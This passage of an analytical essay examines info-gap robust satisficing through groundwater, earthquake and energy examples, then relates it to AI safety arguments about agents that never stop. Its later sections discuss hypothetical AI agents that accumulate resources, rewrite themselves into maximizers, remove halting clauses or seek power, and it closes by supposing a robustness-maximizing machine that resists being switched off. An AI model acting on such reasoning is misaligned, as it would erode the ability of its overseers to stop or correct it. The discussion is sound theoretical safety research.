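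The draft also stated that neither method strictly ranks decisions and that both only summarize trade-offs to inform the people who decide. Sniedovich called this a distortion and collected passages in which other users, and Ben-Haim himself, told readers to choose the most robust option. Ben-Haim's rule does rank options for a fixed requirement, but it no longer settles the choice when people adjust the requirement after seeing the curves. The draft's more modest claim is better for climate policy, where governments disagree about how much damage is acceptable.

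### Groundwater at Los Alamos

*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2013) is based on a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where Harp and Vesselinov worked. In their scenario, a known quantity of a contaminant has soaked into the ground above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. A regulator limits the contaminant's concentration at a point 20 metres from where it enters the aquifer. Engineers can remove part of the contaminant, but removal is expensive, exposes workers to the contaminant and may spread it.

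The main unknown is how fast the contaminant will reach the aquifer. This depends on rain and melting snow, and past records are a poor guide to extreme events. Without any removal, the nominal estimate starts at 1,000 kilograms a year per metre of aquifer depth and falls by about 5 per cent a year. Removing half the contaminant halves the estimate. Harp and Vesselinov say that nobody could narrow the estimate without further fieldwork. They set the limit on the contaminant's concentration at 25 kilograms per cubic metre and hope for 5. The limit is about two-thirds of the salt concentration of seawater, so the numbers can only be illustrations.

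Since the unknown is a whole curve over time, they use an *energy-bound* model, which limits the total squared error instead of the error at each moment. If I(t) is the true flow and Ĩ(t) the estimate, U(h) contains every curve for which

∫ (I − Ĩ)² dt ≤ h² ∫ Ĩ² dt

The concentration at the regulator's point is a weighted sum of past flows. The weight w(τ) measures how much a unit of contaminant that entered τ years ago contributes today. A standard result, the Schwarz inequality, then gives the highest concentration possible at each horizon. Setting it equal to the limit gives

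robustness at time t = (25 − predicted concentration) / √(∫Ĩ² dt · ∫w² dτ)

Like the investor's portfolio formula, this one divides the margin by a measure of how much errors can matter. Because the regulator requires compliance at all times, a decision's robustness is the lowest value over all dates.

Some of the results were:

| Share of contaminant removed | Robustness for a limit of 25 | Opportuneness for a hoped-for 5 |
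|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 6% | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Someone who trusted the estimate and wanted to spend as little as possible would remove just over 4 per cent. The info-gap analysis shows that almost any error in the estimate could then push the concentration over the limit. Harp and Vesselinov add that removing about 76 per cent would lower the predicted concentration to 5. This is inconsistent with the 4 per cent figure, because the predicted concentration is proportional to the amount left. If removing 4 per cent lowers it to 25, removing 76 per cent lowers it to 6.25, and reaching 5 requires removing about 81 per cent.

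They describe a robustness of 0.39 as a fractional error of 39 per cent in the flow, but the tolerable error depends on how it is spread over time. With half the contaminant removed, the predicted concentration peaks at about 13. If the true flow exceeded the estimate by the same proportion throughout, it could be 92 per cent higher before the concentration reached 25. The energy-bound model gives a lower figure because it allows the whole error to fall at the worst time. By their formula, the most damaging flow at a horizon of 0.39 follows the estimate for about ten years, then surges for a few months to roughly four times the estimated rate. An analyst who thinks such surges plausible, perhaps after heavy snow, should use this model. One who mainly doubts the overall level of the estimate should use the fractional-error model, under which the same decision is more than twice as robust.

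As with the flood wall, removing more is always more robust, and removing everything has unlimited robustness. The calculation does not include cost. Harp and Vesselinov suggest removing between 10 and 75 per cent if the decision makers accept more risk and over 75 per cent if they want less, which leaves most of the decision open. They also suggest plotting robustness against cost, so that the laboratory could see where further digging stops adding much protection. It would still have to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

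### Buildings and electricity

Harp and Vesselinov point out that their calculation also fits other systems that respond to an unknown series of impulses. For a building in an earthquake, the ground's acceleration takes the place of the contaminant flow, and the building's sway takes the place of the concentration. Rudolf Drenick, one of the engineers who represented earthquakes by sets before Ben-Haim did, used the Schwarz inequality in this way around 1970.

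For a simple building that sways at a natural frequency ω (in radians per second) with damping ratio ζ, which measures how quickly the swaying dies away, the integral of the squared weights is 1/(4ζω³). Suppose the building sways once a second, so that ω is about 6.3, and has a damping ratio of 0.05. An engineer takes a past earthquake as her estimate. The integral of its squared acceleration is 9 in metres and seconds, and it would make the building sway by 12 centimetres. If the frame can take 20 centimetres, then

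robustness = (0.20 − 0.12) / (3 × 0.142) ≈ 0.19

If dampers double the damping ratio and reduce the predicted sway to 10 centimetres, the robustness rises to about 0.33, because the lower sway leaves more margin and the dampers also make the building less sensitive to errors in the earthquake record.

Both figures look low because the worst earthquake in the set departs from the record in the way that makes this building sway most. The added shaking has the shape of the building's own response to a single jolt, reversed in time, so every push reinforces the sway. Real ground is unlikely to move like that. If every acceleration in the record were scaled up by the same proportion, the sway would stay within the limit for increases of up to 67 per cent. An engineer who treated 0.19 as a 19 per cent margin on the earthquake's strength would therefore strengthen the building more than necessary.

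Energy planners face uncertain prices, demand and wind, and a small change in their budget can reverse the choice info-gap theory recommends. Suppose a factory can buy electricity at a contract price of 55 a unit or on the open market, where its manager expects to pay 50 but may be wrong by an unknown percentage. If her budget is 55 a unit or more, buying everything on contract has unlimited robustness. If her budget is 54, she can't afford a full contract, and her most robust choice is to buy everything on the market, where she can cope with a price rise of 8 per cent. Covering half her needs by contract would lower this to 6 per cent, because the contract's higher price would use up most of the money she has to absorb a rise. Someone who minimizes the expected cost buys on the market whatever the budget, while a maximin planner who thinks the price could rise by 20 per cent always takes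 the contract.

### Testing the advice against events

The rhino and groundwater studies do not meet the standard Hayes and colleagues set in 2013, that users should argue why the method would help in their situation. Regan and colleagues assigned their estimates by judgement and tried several requirements. Harp and Vesselinov assumed both the flow and the limit. This is reasonable because both papers are presented as demonstrations, but their recommendations follow from invented or roughly guessed inputs, so they do not show whether conservation managers or engineers do better with info-gap theory.

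Comparing recommendations inside a model is still useful. Such comparisons showed that the two rhino options are nearly tied, although the paper reports a clear preference, and that two methods gave similar advice about emissions. The tests of robust satisficing in operations research went further, because Long and colleagues scored each decision on simulated data that the planner had not seen. But they drew those data from distributions they chose themselves, so the tests could not measure how often real estimates are wrong or by how much.

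Flood records would allow a test on real events. An analyst could take 200 rivers with records from 1950 to 2020 and use only the years up to 1985 to design a wall for each river. She would do this under several rules, all with the same total budget, and then count how often the later floods would have overtopped the walls. If every wall met a requirement of being overtopped in one year out of a hundred, about 70 such floods would be expected over 35 years on 200 rivers. Neighbouring rivers flood in the same storms, so these 7,000 river-years would be weaker evidence than 7,000 independent ones, and a changing climate would complicate the test.

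A planner who adds the same percentage to every estimate gives all the rivers the same relative margin. A robust satisficer who gives short records larger error weights spends more on the rivers with short records, and should see fewer floods there if her weights are about right. A Bayesian would also spend more on those rivers, for much the same reason, so the test could show whether the extra work of choosing a prior distribution prevents any additional floods.

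## Whether maximizing robustness brings back unlimited optimization

In the flood and groundwater examples, the plans became more robust the more the engineers built or dug, and cost was their only reason to stop. Ben-Haim's rule has no stopping point of its own. Schwartz and colleagues, in a passage that *Tough enough?* quotes, describe their norm as "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome".

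Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Simon's satisficer searches through options that turn up one at a time. She sets an aspiration level, stops at the first option that reaches it, and avoids the effort of looking further. Robust satisficing instead compares the available options side by side. Suppose someone needs a reward of 4 and comes across A first. Under Simon's rule, she would take A, because its estimated reward is 10. Under Ben-Haim's rule, she would go on to B, whose robustness is 3 against A's 1.5, and would drop B for any option with a robustness above 3.

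### Optimizing something

Sniedovich thinks the contrast between satisficing and optimizing is a "non-issue". On his web page *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* he proves that any satisficing problem can be rewritten as an optimization problem. Suppose a traveller wants a path between 125 and 176 kilometres long, and each path scores 1 if its length is in that range and 0 if it is not. The paths with the highest score are exactly the satisfactory ones, so finding a satisfactory path is the same task as maximizing the score. Sniedovich therefore thinks the important question is what to satisfice and what to optimize. He notes that Ben-Haim called the robustness model "robust optimizing" in the 2001 edition of his book and "robust satisficing" in the 2006 edition, although it is an ordinary maximization problem in both.

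He also argues that people who claim satisficing beats optimizing are usually comparing the answers to two different questions. In his example, a couple choose a small, fuel-efficient car for a visit to Paris. A friend objects that it would be useless in a month-long race across the Australian desert, and concludes that satisficing is better than optimizing. Sniedovich gives a mathematical version in which the reward from a setting x is 2ux − x², and u lies between 0 and 1. If u is 0.5, the best setting is 0.5. If the reward must not be negative for any possible u, the only acceptable setting is 0.

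In an info-gap analysis of this example, u may differ from 0.5 by up to h, and the agent requires a reward of at least 0. Any setting x above 0 and up to 1 then has a robustness of (1 − x)/2, so a setting of 0.5 has a robustness of 0.25, and smaller settings have more. A setting of 0 has unlimited robustness because it always yields 0, so the robust satisficer does nothing. Maximizing robustness makes an agent do more only where doing more increases its margin for error.

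Ben-Haim compares the outcome optimizer with the satisficer and concedes that "they both might be optimizing something", but says they differ in the outcome each one seeks. He treats outcome optimization as a special case of satisficing, in which the only adequate outcome is the predicted best.

But the two kinds of objective lead to different behaviour. Sniedovich's score can only be 0 or 1, so a traveller with a path of 130 kilometres already has the highest score and gains nothing by looking further. Sniedovich's theorem therefore doesn't imply that every satisficer strives without limit. Robustness is a distance and often has no highest value, so a robust satisficer may keep looking even when, as in Ben-Haim's account, the requirement is modest.

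### Agents that keep going

AI safety researchers have worried for years that a machine with a modest goal might never stop pursuing it. The best-known arguments come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Alexander Turner. They write about agents that maximize expected utility or accept a sufficient amount of it, and do not extend their arguments to info-gap agents, but each argument bears on robust satisficing in a different way.

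*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion, starts from a passage in which Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could repeatedly test whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specifications. Each test adds less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing it cares about by testing, even a tiny gain is better than stopping, so it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives his name for this kind of failure, "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, to people's detriment.

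Bostrom's agent has a finite requirement, like a robust satisficer, but maximizing robustness could give it a stronger incentive to keep making and counting paperclips. If it needs at least 32 paperclips and has counted exactly 32, then by the zeroing theorem it has no robustness to a miscount, so it has a reason to make more. With an error weight of one paperclip, each spare adds 1 to its robustness. If it needs exactly 32, spares don't help but recounting does. Suppose the count must be right to within half a paperclip and each recount halves the error weight. The robustness is then 0.5 after the first count, and 1, 2 and 4 after successive recounts. Each recount adds more robustness than the last, whereas Bostrom's original agent gains less from each further test.

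In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches some level. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But if the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be an easy way to reach the target, because a maximizer of some quantity can expect at least as much of it as a satisficer can.

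Armstrong added a reader's example to his post. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept a prize of 9, or refuse it and receive 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would refuse it and receive 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximizer.

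Another reader objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no reason to change. That is correct, but the satisficer also has no reason to stay as it is, since a threshold does not rank the actions that reach it. Armstrong's inequality also leaves out the possibility that other agents would punish a maximizer, an exception he mentions.

A robust satisficer already maximizes robustness. Armstrong's argument applies to it in another way, because it might hand its task to a machine that maximizes reward. Suppose the agent needs a reward of at least 4, option B has a robustness of 3, and the agent expects the machine to deliver 20. If the agent gives this estimate an error weight of 8, the machine's robustness is (20 − 4)/8 = 2, and the agent keeps B. With a weight of 4, the machine's robustness is 4, and the agent hands over the task. The error weight could thus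 prevent a risky delegation that an expected-utility satisficer, indifferent between adequate options, might accept, but only if the agent distrusts the machine enough.

Turner's argument doesn't depend on agents changing themselves. His satisficers choose at random among all the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose a robot can go one way to get cherries or the other way to get either apples or bananas. If a valuation ranks cherries best, swapping the value of cherries with that of apples, or with that of bananas, gives a valuation that sends the robot the other way. At least two thirds of such rearrangements therefore favour the side with two fruits, and a satisficer has the same tendency as a maximizer. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are like going towards the side with more fruit, because they keep more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result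 to many kinds of decision-making, including ones that aren't optimal. They find it is enough for the agent's choices to be "retargetable", which roughly means that a change of goal can redirect them.

An info-gap agent can escape this symmetry. Suppose it values the three fruits at 10, 8 and 7 in some order, and gives cherries an error weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 4. If it needs a value of at least 4, cherries have a robustness of at least 3 and the others at most 1.5, so it chooses cherries in all six orders. If it needs at least 9, only the fruit valued at 10 has positive robustness, so it chooses apples or bananas in four of the six orders. An agent with modest needs that distrusts unfamiliar outcomes is less drawn to the side with more options. But if it can first study the apples and bananas until their error weights also fall to 1, the two-thirds tendency returns at every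 requirement below 10.

Such counts are also weak evidence of how likely a real system is to seek power. Engineers don't draw an agent's goal at random from all the rearrangements of a goal, so a majority of rearrangements isn't a probability, for much the same reason that a majority of simulated futures isn't one. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not establish the sort of power-seeking that arguments about existential risk require. The theorems still show that accepting "good enough" does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power, and the comparison with robust satisficing requires only that result.

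### Adding reserves to B

With a fixed choice between A and B, maximizing robustness is harmless, because the agent picks one and has nothing more to do. Now suppose that it has B, needs 4, and can add x units of reserves, such as grain in a barn, each worth one unit of reward. Its least reward at horizon h is 7 + x − h, so

robustness of B with reserves = 3 + x

The robustness is 3 with no reserves, 5 with 2 units, and 103 with 100 units. The requirement stays at 4, but every additional unit of reserves increases the agent's robustness.

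An agent that maximized its chance of success would have much less reason to keep adding reserves. On the bell curve assumed earlier, 2 units of reserves cut B's chance of falling short of 4 from about one in 700 to about one in 3.5 million. Almost any drawback the agent cared about would outweigh the benefit of a third unit. The robustness score, by contrast, rises by 1 for each unit, whether it is the third or the hundredth.

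Putting robustness on a bounded scale doesn't help. The agent could measure it by h/(1 + h), which never reaches 1, but this ranks every pair of options exactly as h does, so the agent would still prefer 101 units to 100. A bounded objective stops an agent only if the agent can reach its maximum, or if something else the agent cares about competes with it.

Costs often keep the most robust level of reserves finite. If storing the reserves reduces the reward by 0.1x², the robustness is 3 + x − 0.1x², which is highest at 5 units, where it is 5.5. Most people and firms face rising costs like this, so a farmer who follows Ben-Haim's rule will not keep building barns indefinitely. But a cost limits the reserves only if it reduces the outcome that the requirement measures. Harm that falls only on the neighbours doesn't enter the calculation.

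### Ways to stop

The simplest limit is saturation, where further effort has no effect on robustness. Suppose B can fail completely but can't yield less than nothing. If the agent holds the 4 units it needs in reserve, it has enough even if B yields nothing, so its robustness is unlimited and more reserves can't increase it. This depends on the agent being sure of its reserves. If the grain may also spoil, losing up to a tenth of its quantity for each unit of the horizon, the robustness is 8 with 20 units, 9 with 40 and 9.9 with 400, approaching 10 without reaching it. An agent that accepts Ben-Haim's premise that every model is wrong somewhere will seldom be sure enough to reach saturation.

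The designer can instead choose a sufficient level of robustness. If a robustness of 5 is enough, the agent can stop at 2 units of reserves. Any larger amount would do too, so the designer must also make the agent prefer the smallest. If it picked at random from amounts between 2 and 100, as Turner's satisficer would, it would end up with more than 10 units over 90% of the time. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisfaction as only a necessary condition of rational choice, which leaves room for this preference.

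Someone also has to decide that 5 is enough, which amounts to deciding that errors beyond a horizon of 5 can be ignored. A maximin chooser sets this kind of bound, and Ben-Haim hoped to avoid it. The designer's bound doesn't have to be exact, because raising the level from 5 to 6 takes only one more unit of reserves, but she does need one.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises a further doubt about stopping rules. An agent that must achieve its goal with probability p may never be certain that it has reached p, and so may keep checking. The puzzle's solution is that the agent only has to reach p, not know that it has. For example, a program that calculates 3 + x and halts when the answer is 5 needs no proof that its calculation is right. One participant replies that a system able to rewrite itself would probably remove a halting clause if it understood that the clause prevented it from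 pursuing its goal more effectively. Another suggests that the agent should choose at random among sufficient actions, perhaps favouring doing nothing, but adds that an agent below the threshold would still have a reason to turn itself into an optimizer.

The agent could also have to meet requirements about what else it does. Suppose the reserves are of water from a river, and the river must not lose more than 6 units. If the loss could be as high as x(1 + h), the robustness for this requirement is 6/x − 1, which falls as the reserves grow:

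| Reserves x | Robustness of the reward | Robustness of the limit on side effects | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | unlimited | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent maximizes the smaller of its two robustness figures, so it stops at about 1.16 units, where the two figures are equal (x² + 4x = 6) and its robustness is about 4.16. If the designer also sets a sufficient level of robustness, she has to choose one that both requirements can meet together. A level of 5 is impossible, because the reward requirement needs at least 2 units and the river requirement allows at most 1. With a level of 4, anything from 1 to 1.2 units will do.

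Readers of Armstrong's post discuss the same device for expected utility. One proposes combining several thresholds into one by taking the smallest margin. Another thinks that including more concerns in the combined goal makes it harder for an agent to meet them all while neglecting those left out, because many things people value go together. That gives some protection, but only against omitted harms that are linked to something on the list. For example, a limit on the river's loss would reduce flooding in a village upstream only by keeping the reservoir small.

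The designer must also decide how to weigh errors in side effects against errors in the reward. If she halves the error weight on the river's loss, the agent takes about 1.77 units instead of 1.16. The agent may be able to reduce that weight itself by measuring the river. With a hundredth of the original weight, it would take about 5.5 units, and its robustness would be about 8.5. The requirement on the river keeps the reserves below 6 units and the robustness below 9, but further measurement always brings the agent a little closer to both, so it always has a reason to keep surveying the river.

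Restricting the agent's available actions is the most reliable limit where people can enforce it. If the agent may hold only 0, 1 or 2 units, it holds 2. The applied studies worked this way, since Regan and colleagues gave their analysis three ways to save the rhinos and no way to add others. But the people who write the list have to foresee what each action does and exclude any that would give the agent new options, such as borrowing money or hiring a contractor. A fixed list also gives up some of the benefit of searching for better actions. *Tough enough?* notes that analysts using Robust Decision Making encourage participants to propose new strategies that might be more robust than the current ones. If an agent did this for itself, its list would no longer be fixed.

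A deadline can have a similar effect. The reading group's summary lists short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals among the things that make large investments less worthwhile for an agent. If a unit of reserves takes a day to collect and the reward is due in two days, the agent can collect at most two units. The agent must also not care what happens after the deadline, or it may keep checking whether it succeeded.

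Some researchers would replace the decision rule. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take. An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a chosen level of expected reward and has no reason to exceed it.

### Compared with an outcome optimizer

Outcome optimization has the same problem. An outcome optimizer that can add free reserves to B predicts a reward of 7 + x, so it also adds them without limit, even if it needs only 4.

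The robust satisficer is safer than an outcome optimizer when the options include extreme plans. Suppose a third option has an estimate of 100 but an error weight of 50 because nobody has tried anything like it. An outcome optimizer chooses it. For an agent that needs 4, the option's robustness is 96/50 = 1.92, which is lower than B's, so a robust satisficer keeps B. This protection matters most when an agent searches thousands of plans, because the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options.

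This protection depends on how well the agent chooses the weights. If the agent gave the untried plan a weight of 20 instead of 50, the plan's robustness would be 4.8 and the agent would choose it over B. Switching to the plan would be justified if the agent had learned enough to lower the weight, but overconfidence could lead it to the same choice.

A robust satisficer may also add safeguards that an outcome optimizer wouldn't. Suppose each unit of some safeguard lowers B's predicted reward by 0.2, and x units divide B's error weight by 1 + x. The outcome optimizer adds none, because every unit lowers the predicted reward. The robustness for a requirement of 4 is (3 − 0.2x)(1 + x), which is highest at 7 units, so the robust satisficer adds 7 and accepts a predicted reward of 5.6. For a person this would be ordinary prudence, like paying for insurance. For a machine, the possible errors might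 include being switched off before it has met its requirement, and then the safeguards that increase its robustness most could be ones that prevent people from switching it off.
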